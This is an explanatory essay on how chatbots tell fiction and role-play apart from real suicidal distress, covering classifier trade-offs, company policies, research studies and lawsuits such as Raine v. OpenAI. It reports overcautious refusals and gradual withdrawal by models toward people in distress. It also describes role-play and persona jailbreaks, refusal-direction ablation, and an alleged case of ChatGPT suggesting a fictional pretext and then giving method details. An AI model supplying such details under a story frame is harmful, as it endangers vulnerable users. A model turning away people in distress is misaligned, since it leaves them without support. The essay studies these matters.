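# How a conversational AI can tell pretend play from real distress

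## What has to be told apart, and how a chatbot does it

People use chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to write stories, joke and play characters, and some of what they write concerns suicide, self-harm or violence. Some people also tell a chatbot about their own distress, sometimes inside a story. The same words can require very different replies, depending on whether they come from a novelist who wants the next paragraph or a person in danger who needs help. Anthropic tests its models on such messages and calls users' intentions "often genuinely ambiguous". It lists fiction, research questions and indirect expressions of distress among its unclear cases.

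In four invented examples, users send a chatbot the line "I don't want to be here tomorrow". The first user writes it at the end of a message about a terrible month in their own life. This is a sincere disclosure, a statement in which the user, speaking for themselves, reveals real distress, danger or intent. The second pastes in a chapter of a novel in which a character says the line to her sister. The chapter is a fictional frame, which is anything that marks words as belonging to a story, role or game and not to the speaker's own life. The third, a student who has revised chemistry with the chatbot all evening, is writing about an exam at nine the next morning. The fourth is in a role-play, a conversation in which the user, the model or both speak as characters. The user, playing a shipwrecked sailor, says the line to the chatbot's captain. Half an hour earlier, the user had mentioned,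 out of character, that they no longer sleep or answer their friends, so the line may be only part of the story or the user may also mean it.

### Three questions that get confused

People arguing about such cases tend to conflate three questions: whether the text is fictional, whether the person typing it is at risk, and whether the reply, which would work the same way for anyone who read it, would be dangerous in the real world. Answering one question doesn't answer the other two, and it is easy to think of a case for each of the eight combinations of answers.

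| Fictional? | Speaker at risk? | Answer dangerous? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | A student asks how crisis helplines began |
| No | No | Yes | A curious user asks for practical detail about a method of suicide |
| No | Yes | No | A user in despair asks how to tell a friend |
| No | Yes | Yes | A user in despair asks for a method |
| Yes | No | No | A novelist asks for a funeral scene |
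| Yes | No | Yes | A novelist asks for a scene accurate enough to copy |
| Yes | Yes | No | A user gives a character their own despair and asks for the next page |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The same user asks for the character's act in usable detail |

Someone who isn't writing a novel could send the same request as the novelist, for a scene accurate enough to copy. That would be a role-play jailbreak, which uses a fictional frame to get real, usable content that the model would otherwise withhold. The reply would be equally dangerous whether or not the sender was writing a novel.

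When the subject is violence, the chatbot also has to judge whether the speaker might hurt somebody else. OpenAI writes in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that people talk to ChatGPT about violence in ways that are "fictional, historical, political, personal, or potentially dangerous", and that it trains the model to recognise the difference.

Some software already uses something close to this three-way split. *Moderation*, OpenAI's developer guide to its free content-labelling model, lists three labels for self-harm. One covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts it, another covers content in which the speaker expresses an intention to do it, and a third covers encouragement or instructions. The intent label roughly matches the risk question, and the instructions label roughly matches the danger question, but no label corresponds to fiction. A diary entry and a chapter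 of a novel can both count as depicting self-harm. The guide's example is a single frame from a war film, which scores about 0.86 out of 1 for violence although nobody is in danger. The intent label is also hard to apply to the sailor, because it depends on who "the speaker" is.

The questions are separate, but the answer to one can change what a model should do about another. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how it wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb. The assistant should calculate the volume if the user simply asks, but refuse if the user has said they plan to build the bomb. OpenAI's reason for refusing is that helping after a user has stated an illicit purpose would amount to endorsing it.

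### Two kinds of mistake

A system that sorts messages can make two kinds of mistake. In a false alarm, it treats play or fiction as real danger. In a missed disclosure, it treats real distress as play, fiction or an ordinary task. As a hypothetical example, suppose a safety classifier, a model separate from the chatbot that labels messages or conversations by risk, checks 1,000 conversations that mention suicide, and the user is in real distress in 100 of them.

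| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real distress | 80 | 20 (missed disclosures) | 100 |
| Play, fiction or other harmless talk | 90 (false alarms) | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 170, or about 47%. So a classifier with respectable sensitivity and specificity can still be wrong in more than half of its flags. Its precision would be even lower if the base rate, the share of all conversations in which the danger is real, were lower.

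Engineers often call sensitivity "recall". OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a trade-off between precision and recall, and the company accepts some false positives in order to detect a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

*Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) shows how far a designer can push that trade. One of the language-model agents in its detector has instructions to be "ultra-sensitive" and to label a text as suicidal when in doubt. The instructions list stories or metaphors about suffering as suicidal patterns, and they include nervousness about asking someone out as an example of a text to flag. An agent that followed these instructions would miss very little, but it would also flag the novel chapter and the exam joke. Its output is therefore useful only if a later step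 removes the false alarms.

To use any such table, somebody has to know which row a conversation belongs in. In the case of the shipwrecked sailor, perhaps nobody knows, including the user.

### Where the judgment happens

In a deployed chatbot, several stages contribute to deciding whether a line is play, and the company can change each one separately.

Developers train a model before it talks with users. In reinforcement learning, they reward suitable answers until the model produces them more reliably. Anthropic judges which answers are suitable using human feedback and material it generates from its own idea of Claude's character, and in-house experts advise on sensitive conversations. OpenAI drew on more than 170 clinicians, some of whom wrote ideal replies while others rated the model's. OpenAI reports that the clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time,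 so for roughly a quarter of judgments developers have no expert consensus to train toward.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives some idea of the behaviour the company trains towards. It says the assistant should respond supportively whenever the context strongly suggests a credible risk to the user's life, even if the user has stated no suicidal intent. In one of its examples, a user who has lost a job and cannot pay the rent asks where to buy an everyday object that could be used for self-harm. The intended reply addresses the danger and does not say where to buy the object. By that standard, the plain-speaking user in the invented example should also get a supportive answer, despite having said nothing explicit. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) adds principles for users aged 13 to 17. These documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model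 Spec* (2026) concedes that training can lag behind the Spec and can never cover every context.

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains the core instructions for one Claude model as of November 2026, and it handles the three questions in different passages. On fiction, Claude should write creative content about invented characters and should not refuse a request merely because it is playful or hypothetical. On danger, a weapon specification is still a weapon specification when the user calls it fictional. On risk, Claude should put the wellbeing of a person in distress ahead of the task, and should withhold information that could serve self-harm from anyone who has mentioned distress. The guidance for ambiguous cases is thin. Claude should try to make sure the person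 is happy and going about things in a healthy way, but it is hard to tell from this what the captain should reply to the sailor.

Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, reports that Anthropic also adds unpublished blocks of instructions to the published prompt, depending on which features are switched on. Part of the evidence is a Claude model's own account of its instructions. Such an account is weak evidence by itself, but this one included rules for ending a conversation that are not in the published text.

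A safety classifier works alongside the chatbot. Anthropic's, for instance, flags both possible suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's own life, from passing wishes to a plan) and fiction about suicide. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a two-step process for some subjects, including self-harm. Small, fast classifiers with high recall first pick out content that touches the subject, and a slower reasoning model then reviews it. The ultra-sensitive agent would need the same division of labour, with a quick first step that misses little and a slower second step that discards false alarms.

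OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports scores for the three self-harm labels on a scale from 0 to 1 that summarises precision across all levels of recall. Depiction scored 0.841, intent 0.826 and instructions 0.673. The gap suggests that the instructions label is less accurate but does not establish it, because this kind of score also depends on how common each type of content is in the test set, and the tests date from September 2024.

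The product's response is the part the user notices. The chatbot can answer, refuse, or answer the safe part of a request and decline the rest. OpenAI may also pass a sensitive conversation to a different, safer model. On Claude.ai, a flag from the classifier brings up a crisis banner, which shows helpline details beside the chat without ending it.

When OpenAI's automated systems flag an account or a conversation for possible violence, trained human reviewers look at the surrounding messages and at the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI says this is because automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". The reviewers can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate. If the conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police, even if the user has not named a target, a means and a time.

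For self-harm the outside contact is usually someone close. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive a notice of possible acute distress. Adults can nominate a person themselves, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out what follows:

1. Automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
2. ChatGPT warns the user that the company may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start that conversation directly.
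3. A small team of trained reviewers examines the case, if possible in under an hour.
4. If they share the concern, the contact gets a brief message with the general reason and no transcript.

OpenAI admits that such a notice may not always reflect exactly what the person is going through. A needless message to a novelist's sister is much more serious than a needless banner, which is only a small nuisance.

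### What text leaves out

A friend who heard the line in person would have the speaker's voice and face to go by. The friend might also know about the exam, or remember how the speaker sounded during a bad winter two years ago. People rely on play signals, which are cues such as exaggeration, a smile or "let's pretend" that show an act is not in earnest, and many of these are lost in typed text. The setting is lost too, so the same seven words can come from two teenagers typing for a laugh at a sleepover or from one teenager alone at three in the morning.

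OpenAI acknowledges that the assistant can observe only the current interaction and "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent" or what happens afterwards. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a way to restore some of the missing history, using short factual notes that carry safety-relevant context from one chat to later ones for a limited time. Tone of voice can also be missing, even though people can now talk aloud to chatbots. OpenAI's moderation model accepts only text and images, so an application that depends on it for spoken conversations has to send a transcript.

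### Four views and what divides them

There are four main views on what a model should do when it cannot tell whether a user is pretending or in real distress. The first is that it should judge dangerous content the same way in fiction as in fact, because usable instructions are still usable inside a story. The second is that it should treat an adult's fiction as fiction, because dark subjects are an ordinary part of writing and most writers are not confessing. The third is that it should consider the whole conversation, not just one message, because the conversation may show whether the character or the user is speaking. The fourth is that the model will often be unable to tell, so it should ask, or offer help in a form that suits either case.

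A company can hold more than one of these at once, because they start from different questions. The first is mainly about danger, for example, while the appeal to the whole conversation is an attempt to settle risk. They conflict when a model has to choose one reply to the sailor, and which reply looks best depends on five further questions:

1. Can people tell pretending from real feeling, even with voice and face to help them?
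2. Can anyone judge sincerity from written words alone? If not, a longer conversation may add less than its advocates hope.
3. Do current models catch distress inside fiction?
4. Can the same words be both play and disclosure? If they can, taking fiction as fiction will sometimes mean missing the person who wrote it.
5. Which mistake costs more, the false alarm or the missed disclosure?

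## The view that dangerous content should be judged the same in fiction as in fact

The first of the four views is that a chatbot's reply should be judged by what it contains, even when it is fiction. If a chatbot would refuse to give a stranger working instructions for suicide or for an attack on other people, it should also refuse to write a character who gives them, because a reader can still use them. People who hold this view can still accept dark subjects, since a novel can include a suicide, a funeral and a family's grief without including instructions a reader could follow. Anthropic's published system prompt already applies this rule to weapon specifications.

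Another argument for this view is that a fictional frame proves little. Someone in danger can say that a request is for a novel as easily as a novelist can. The chatbot could ask to see the manuscript, but a user could produce a page within a minute, perhaps with another chatbot's help.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for usable detail about a method. Of these, 50 intend to use it and the other 950 are writing novels. At first the chatbot refuses everybody. All 950 writers mention their novels, and 10 of the other 50 claim to be writing one too, so about 1% of the people who mention a novel are in danger (10 of 960). Then the company decides to give the detail to anyone who mentions a novel. Word gets round, and the remaining 40 start mentioning one as well. Now 5% of the people who mention a novel are in danger, the same share as among everyone who asks, so mentioning a novel no longer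 helps the chatbot tell who is in danger.

Much of the same material is already available in libraries and through search engines. This weakens the case for refusing, but perhaps not by much, because a chatbot also answers follow-up questions and tailors its answers to the user's circumstances.

### Why a story can get past a refusal

Role-play jailbreaks exploit the way developers train chatbots. A language model first learns to continue text. Later training rewards it for following a user's set-up and staying in character, and further training teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. These lessons can conflict in a story. If a character is an expert, the most likely next line is whatever an expert would say, and a refusal would break the scene. Refusal training may also include more direct requests than fictional ones, which would make the model more reliable at recognising the direct ones.

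Experiments on the inside of models suggest that refusal is a fairly separable part of what they do. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, examined activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations for harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference:

d = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless)

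In two small models, Goel and colleagues removed the part of every activation that lay along a "refusal direction". They replaced the activation h at a given layer with h′ = h − (h · d̂)d̂, where d̂ is the refusal direction d scaled to length one. Phi-4-mini's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 95% to 12%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 87% to 2%. Removing a random direction made almost no difference. This is only indirect evidence about role-play, because a user who writes a story can't edit activations and the researchers did not test fictional frames. But it suggests that a model can lose most of its refusals without any change to the rest of its training.

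Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, used an automated method to make models adopt personas, which raised GPT-4's rate of harmful answers from 0.23% to 42.5%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result shows how large the effect can be, but not the rate in current models. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) cites adversarial tests in which jailbreaks led models to provide information that could assist a suicide attempt.

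### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) in San Francisco on 26 August. They are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, negligence, defective design, failure to warn and unfair business practices.

The parents allege that Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork. In December he told it that he found the possibility of suicide calming. They say that from January 2025 ChatGPT gave him information about methods, sometimes with crisis resources, and that by 10 March he was openly describing his own suicidal thoughts to it.

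Later that month, according to the complaint, ChatGPT was the first to bring up fiction. It offered to help Adam make the material accurate if he was asking as a writer, and to support him if he was asking for personal reasons. ChatGPT at first resisted his next question and gave him crisis resources, but it supplied the detail after he gave a fictional reason. His parents argue that the offer taught him how to get round the safeguards, and that ChatGPT had recognised he was probably asking for himself. If they are right, the fictional frame was even easier to use than its critics assume, because Adam did not have to think of it.

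The case is weaker support for the first view than it may appear. According to his parents, ChatGPT had been giving Adam information about methods for about two months before it offered to help with fiction, and the complaint mentions no story in those earlier exchanges. The parents also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, and had recorded that Adam was 16. A rule about fiction alone would not have addressed most of this. Someone who thinks a chatbot should judge the whole conversation could cite the case just as fairly.

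The Raines want damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to verify users' ages, tell parents when a child expresses suicidal ideation, make ChatGPT refuse questions about self-harm and suicide methods in a way no user can circumvent, and end some conversations automatically. The formal request at the end of the complaint would end conversations when users discuss "self-harm or suicide methods", but an earlier paragraph would end them for "self-harm content", which is broader. Under the broader wording, ChatGPT might have ended the conversation in December 2024, when Adam had mentioned suicide but, as far as the complaint shows, had not asked how to do anything. The parents contend that OpenAI already had the technology. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that the company uses it to block requests for copyrighted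 material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

OpenAI filed its defence on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death "a tragedy" and said a full reading of the chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it. OpenAI says the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

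These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the parents also say that ChatGPT suggested Adam seek help. Their complaint is that it then continued the conversation. So a court could accept OpenAI's figure and still have to decide whether the referrals were enough and what caused the death.

The litigation was still at an early stage in August 2026. On 30 January a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, had grouped the Raines' suit with others against OpenAI so that one court could handle their shared issues. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 suits, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. By July there were about two dozen. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reports that the plaintiffs'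 lawyers expected at least 50, and that the proceedings could last for years. In August another judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Eight state attorneys general have since brought their own suits against the company. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, compare these suits to earlier state claims against Meta.

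### Rules for under-18s

Three weeks after the Raines sued OpenAI, the company announced a rule for teenagers that takes this view further than most people who hold it would for adults. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers "even in a creative writing setting", although it should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. He added that OpenAI puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom.

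The argument about usable instructions doesn't by itself support a ban this wide. A 15-year-old who wants to write about a classmate's funeral isn't asking for anything dangerous, but a chatbot that may not discuss suicide at all can't help with the story. The ban needs another reason, such as a belief that the subject itself is risky for teenagers or that a chatbot is too likely to misjudge which of them are in danger.

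OpenAI's later descriptions are softer. When it published its Under-18 Principles in December 2025, OpenAI described guiding the model to take "extra care" with self-harm and suicide, offering teenagers safer alternatives, and encouraging them to seek support offline. But CDO Magazine reports that, under the Principles, models should avoid first-person sexual or violent role-play with teenagers, even when it isn't graphic, and that calling a request fictional or educational doesn't lift the limits.

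Teenagers have had their own version of ChatGPT since August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promises "age-appropriate" protections on self-harm and violence but does not mention creative writing. Fortune (2026) describes restrictions on content about suicide and self-harm, which could range from a ban on the whole subject to a ban on graphic detail. It is therefore unclear whether a teenager can now get ChatGPT's help with a story about suicide.

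Any such rule depends on knowing who is a teenager. OpenAI places users in the teen version if they say they are 13 to 17, or if its software estimates from their use of ChatGPT that they are under 18. OpenAI says it applies the teen rules when in doubt. Adults wrongly placed in the teen version can verify their age to leave it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*. A teenager misclassified as an adult gets the adult rules and may have little reason to correct the error. Age is still easier to check than intent, because users can prove their age with an identity document but have no similar way to prove that they are writing a novel.

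Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, took a blunter approach. The company was facing a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old user, when it announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. This avoids having to judge whether a young user's role-play is sincere, but it ends all such role-play, most of which is harmless. Stan (2026) reported in June 2026, in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, that the company had settled the lawsuit.

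### What refusal does to someone in distress

The main objection to strict rules is that they can turn away the people they are meant to protect. A user in despair who asks for nothing dangerous may use the same words as someone who asks for a method. If the chatbot reacts only to the words, it will refuse both.

Goel and colleagues tested how eight models respond to about 3,200 social-media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, 1,504 of them from a peer-support forum on Reddit. Each model received each post under four conditions. The conditions differed in whether the model also received labels for the content, such as a note that the post concerned self-harm, and whether it received a protocol, written with clinicians, on how to acknowledge distress, check someone's immediate safety and connect them with support.

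A separate model, GPT-5-nano, labelled whether each reply was a refusal to engage and checked it for 29 possible faults, including ignoring the disclosure, expressing stigma and giving wrong information. In the table, a risky reply is one with at least one fault.

| The model received | Refusals | Risky replies |
|---|---|---|
| The post alone | 21% to 28% in Phi-4-mini, 10% to 19% in Llama-3.1-8B, 3% to 7% in GPT-4o-mini, close to zero in most others | 18% to 64% on the Reddit posts, depending on the model |
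| The post and labels | Fewer | On the Reddit posts, significantly more in four of the eight models and significantly fewer in none |
| The post and the protocol | Fewer in the models that had refused most | Significantly fewer in 22 of 24 comparisons |
| The post, labels and the protocol | Similar to the protocol alone | Significantly fewer in all 24 comparisons, down to 2% to 3% on the Reddit posts |

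Labels made the models more willing to answer but did not improve the answers. On the Reddit posts, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, while its risky replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. With the label, Gemma-3-27B ignored fewer disclosures in another set of posts, but its rate of wrong information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. The errors included suggesting irrelevant or unreliable support services and advising people to escalate unnecessarily.

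The refusal direction helps explain why models turn these users away. Goel and colleagues had calculated it without any examples about suicide, yet it predicted which disclosures Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B would refuse. In random pairs of one refused and one answered disclosure, it ranked the refused one higher 73% to 93% of the time, depending on the model and the set of posts. Removing the direction almost eliminated explicit refusals. So these two models seem to turn away people in distress partly through the same mechanism that makes them refuse dangerous requests. As Goel and colleagues point out, this doesn't prove that the models mistake a disclosure for a dangerous request.

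Removing refusal did not make the models safer, however. On a set of Reddit posts chosen to include many that Phi-4-mini had refused, the share of risky replies rose from 44.7% to 71.4%. The researchers also gave Phi-4-mini the guidance and then restored the part of the refusal direction that the guidance had suppressed. Refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of replies were risky. This suggests that most of the guidance's benefit came from better replies rather than fewer refusals.

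These results are limited evidence about fiction because the posts were plain disclosures, each sent on its own. Most of the models were also small. The checklist and the protocol cover many of the same things, so some of the improvement may only show that the models followed instructions. Nobody measured whether the replies helped a person in distress.

### When a chatbot withdraws gradually

A chatbot can also discourage someone without refusing. Judd and colleagues recruited 43 mental health professionals, three of them trainees, to talk to an open model called OLMo-2-32b in July 2025. The clinicians played five fictional clients, so the distress was role-play, though the model had no way to detect this. Each client made seven statements, each revealing one risk factor, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, and the order varied by client. The clinicians put the statements in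 their own words and checked each reply for features that clinical guidelines recommend.

The model almost always expressed empathy and told the client to seek help. Only 14% of its 829 replies invited the client to keep talking about the problem, and by the seventh turn the model was 16% as likely to do so as on the first. For a client who had just disclosed past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation on the seventh turn was 0.8%.

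Over the same turns, the odds of the model explicitly naming the risk rose by about 62% every two turns, so its withdrawal can't simply be due to a failure to detect the danger. It seems to have offered less conversation as it detected more risk, which is close to the opposite of what the clinicians wanted. The study tested only one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven risk factors, so the exact rates may not carry over to other chatbots.

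The missing invitations matter because talking about suicide does not seem to cause it. Judd and colleagues cite research finding that asking about suicide in clinical settings does not induce suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. They also cite a review of nearly 50 years of trials in which treatments that addressed suicide directly worked better than those that avoided it. This evidence comes from human care, and a chatbot may not have the same effect. Still, it counts against ending a conversation merely because someone mentions suicide. A rule that did so would eliminate the invitations, for some users on the first turn.

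### Withholding instructions without ending the conversation

Defenders of the first view can accept all of this and still hold that an AI should refuse to give instructions. Goel and colleagues themselves say that firm limits may be right for a request for self-harm instructions but need not extend to the distress around it. If a novelist wants a scene accurate enough to copy, the AI can write the scene, with the sister, the phone call and the empty room, but leave out the detail that a reader could use. If a user in despair asks for a method, the AI can decline to describe one and ask whether they are safe right now. The intended reply in OpenAI's example of the user who has lost a job follows the same pattern.

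This makes the Raines' two main proposals for ChatGPT's conduct easier to separate. Refusals that no user can circumvent would fit the first view well. Automatically ending conversations would add protection mainly if a chatbot that keeps talking eventually gives in. The parents allege that this happened to Adam, and that ChatGPT resisted at first but provided details once he gave fiction as his reason. If models can't keep refusing through a long, emotional conversation, ending it may be the only dependable way to withhold the information. If they can, ending it prevents very little and cuts off someone who may have nobody else to talk to at that moment. The single posts in *Risk and Refusal* can't show whether models keep refusing, since nobody pressed them a second time.

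Even in this narrower form, the first view does not help with the shipwrecked sailor. The user playing the sailor has not asked for information, so the captain has nothing to withhold. A rule about dangerous content would allow any ordinary reply, including one that continues the shipwreck story.

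## The view that an adult's fiction should be taken as fiction

The second view is that when an adult asks for a story, a chatbot should help with it, however dark. Suicide and violence are among the oldest subjects in literature. Sophocles, Shakespeare, Flaubert and Tolstoy all wrote suicides into major works, and crime fiction relies heavily on murder. A chatbot that treated these subjects as warning signs would be of little use to serious novelists, or to the much larger number of people who write game scripts and fan fiction for fun.

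Nearly all adults who ask a chatbot for a scene about suicide are in no danger. Suppose 1 in 200 is at risk. A chatbot that stopped all of them to ask about their safety would bother 199 people who were not at risk for each one who was. The real share could be higher, since people in distress may be drawn to the subject, but it would have to be much higher before most of the interruptions were justified.

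Many writers also think, as a matter of dignity, that they should be able to write a heroine's death with a chatbot without explaining why, as they can with a word processor. If the chatbot did ask, writers who are well could not prove it, since a writer in distress could lie and give the same answer.

### What an author commits to

The philosopher John Searle gave this view some theoretical support in "The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse" (1975). He started from ordinary assertion, in which a speaker commits to a claim being true, to having some evidence for it, and to believing it. If a newspaper reporter writes that a ship has sunk, readers can ask how she knows, and they can call her a liar if she made it up.

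A novelist can write the same sentence and take on none of these commitments. According to Searle, she only pretends to assert it. She does write the words, but conventions she shares with her readers suspend the rules that normally connect an assertion to the world, so she deceives nobody. In a first-person story she also pretends to be the narrator, which is roughly what the user playing the shipwrecked sailor does. On this account, when the sailor says "I don't want to be here tomorrow", the user has said nothing about their own wishes.

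Other parts of Searle's essay are less helpful to the second view. He argued that a text is fiction because of what its author intends, and that no feature of its wording or meaning makes it so. The reporter and the novelist could therefore write identical sentences. His account explains what follows if a user is pretending, but it doesn't help a chatbot find out whether they are. Searle also thought that authors sometimes make sincere assertions in the middle of a novel, as a user could in a role-play. His example was the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*, about happy and unhappy families, which he took to be Tolstoy's real opinion.

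### OpenAI's rule for adults

Altman set out OpenAI's version of this view in the September 2025 post that also announced the stricter rule for teenagers. He wrote that ChatGPT should not give instructions for suicide by default, but should help an adult who wants to write a story that depicts a suicide. He presented this as a much harder case than flirtatious talk, which adults can also have on request. OpenAI's internal phrase for the principle is "Treat our adult users like adults", which Altman explained as extending freedom as far as possible without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom.

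He did not say what should happen when the adult wants the instructions in the story. The *Model Spec* is more specific. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI tells the assistant to go along with role-play and creative requests without imposing an objective point of view. The assistant can invent government statistics for a satirical article, because the user doesn't expect them to be true. It can also write extreme gore, which it normally avoids, in an artistic context. When a user's intent is unclear and nothing else rules the request out, the assistant should typically assume the best and comply. It should never ask users about their intent to decide whether to refuse. This rule is close to saying that writers don't have to prove anything to a tool.

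The assistant should not give detailed, actionable steps for harming people in any context, including fiction. The only exception is for text the user has supplied. A thriller writer can paste in a chapter that contains such steps and have the assistant translate it or fix the grammar, but the assistant should not fill gaps or refine the dangerous parts. This exception does not override OpenAI's separate rule against enabling self-harm. Sexual content involving minors is prohibited without exception.

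OpenAI's approach to cover stories varies with the subject. The assistant can tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to look out for, although a thief could ask the same question. OpenAI treats any abuse of the answer as the user's misuse and may act against their account. It is stricter about political persuasion aimed at one individual. If a user describes themselves and asks the assistant to change their vote, it should give only general arguments, because otherwise people could get around the rule by posing as whoever they hoped to influence. The difference seems to depend on how much the assistant would give away if the user were lying. By that reasoning, it can take a self-described novelist's word when the request is for a sad scene, but not when it is for a usable method.

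OpenAI has since reorganised the document's guidance around five values, in a version announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people intend. This could make the model less willing to treat a story as only fiction if the user's earlier chats suggest distress. But the overall change is probably modest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. He also complained that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to guide a model in difficult cases.

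### AI Dungeon's filter

In December 2019 the Utah startup Latitude launched AI Dungeon, a text game in which players type what their characters do and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude built the game on technology from OpenAI (Simonite, 2021, *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*). Early in 2021 the company learned that players were publishing stories depicting the sexual exploitation of children.

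AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* gives Latitude's account of what followed. OpenAI changed its content policy to prohibit such stories, and Latitude agreed with the change. But Latitude had very little time to choose between writing its own filter and adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude rushed to write its own filter.

The filter flagged a lot of innocent writing. Some players complained that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" triggered a warning, according to the Wired report excerpted in the AI Incident Database. The first version also banned players automatically, some by mistake. Staff then reviewed flagged stories. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* quotes the company as saying it did this to improve the model, enforce its policies and comply with the law. Because the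 filter was so often wrong, the staff must have read some private stories that broke no rule.

Some of the players were banned for text the model had written. Its training data contained sexual material about children, so it sometimes produced such material unprompted. In any role-play where the model writes much of the text, a transcript may look alarming because of what the model contributed.

In May 2021 Latitude found that someone had posted around 100 clippings from players' stories on 4chan, an anonymous message board. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor who was labelling data for one of OpenAI's vendors. Latitude says it neither knew about nor permitted the sharing of that data.

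Latitude stopped reviewing stories by hand in August 2021. Under its later rules, AI Dungeon does not flag, suspend or ban players for anything they do in an unpublished single-player story. The limits apply to the model's replies instead. The model generates several possible replies to each input, and if one fails the filter, the player can get another.

The dispute is better evidence about privacy and hurried filters than about sincerity. Latitude wasn't looking for players in distress, and it wanted to block material that it would ban from fiction anyway. Still, its later rules apply the second view about as fully as a company could. The obvious drawback is that nobody at Latitude would see a sincere disclosure if a player put one into a private story.

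### A poem at a California high school

The Supreme Court of California's *In re George T* (2004) concerned a 15-year-old, George, who had been at his school for about two weeks. On 16 March 2001, eleven days after a fatal shooting at another California high school, he handed a classmate, Mary, a poem he had written, labelled "Dark Poetry". Its narrator calls himself evil inside and says he "can be the next kid" to bring guns to school and kill students. In an accompanying note, George told Mary that the poems described him and his feelings, and asked whether they described hers.

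Mary left the campus in fear and emailed her English teacher the next day. The teacher told the principal and the police. Officers went to the house where George was staying, collected two guns that belonged to his uncle, and took George into custody. A juvenile court found that he had made criminal threats against Mary and another girl he had given the poem to, and ordered him to spend 100 days in juvenile hall.

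On 22 July 2004 the Supreme Court reversed this. Los Angeles Times' *Teen's Poem Not a Threat, Justices Rule* reports that the decision was unanimous and would clear George's record. Under California law, a criminal threat must be so "unequivocal, unconditional, immediate, and specific" that it conveys a serious purpose and an immediate prospect of being carried out. The justices found that most of the poem only described feelings. The line about guns came closest to a threat, but it used "can", which does not mean "will". Mary had misread the line, telling her teacher George had written that he was "going to be" the next person to do it.

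The court added that poems are ambiguous by nature and that reasonable people don't read them literally. The circumstances might still have made the meaning clear, but George had no history of conflict with the girls, made no threatening gesture, and did nothing to suggest an attack was close.

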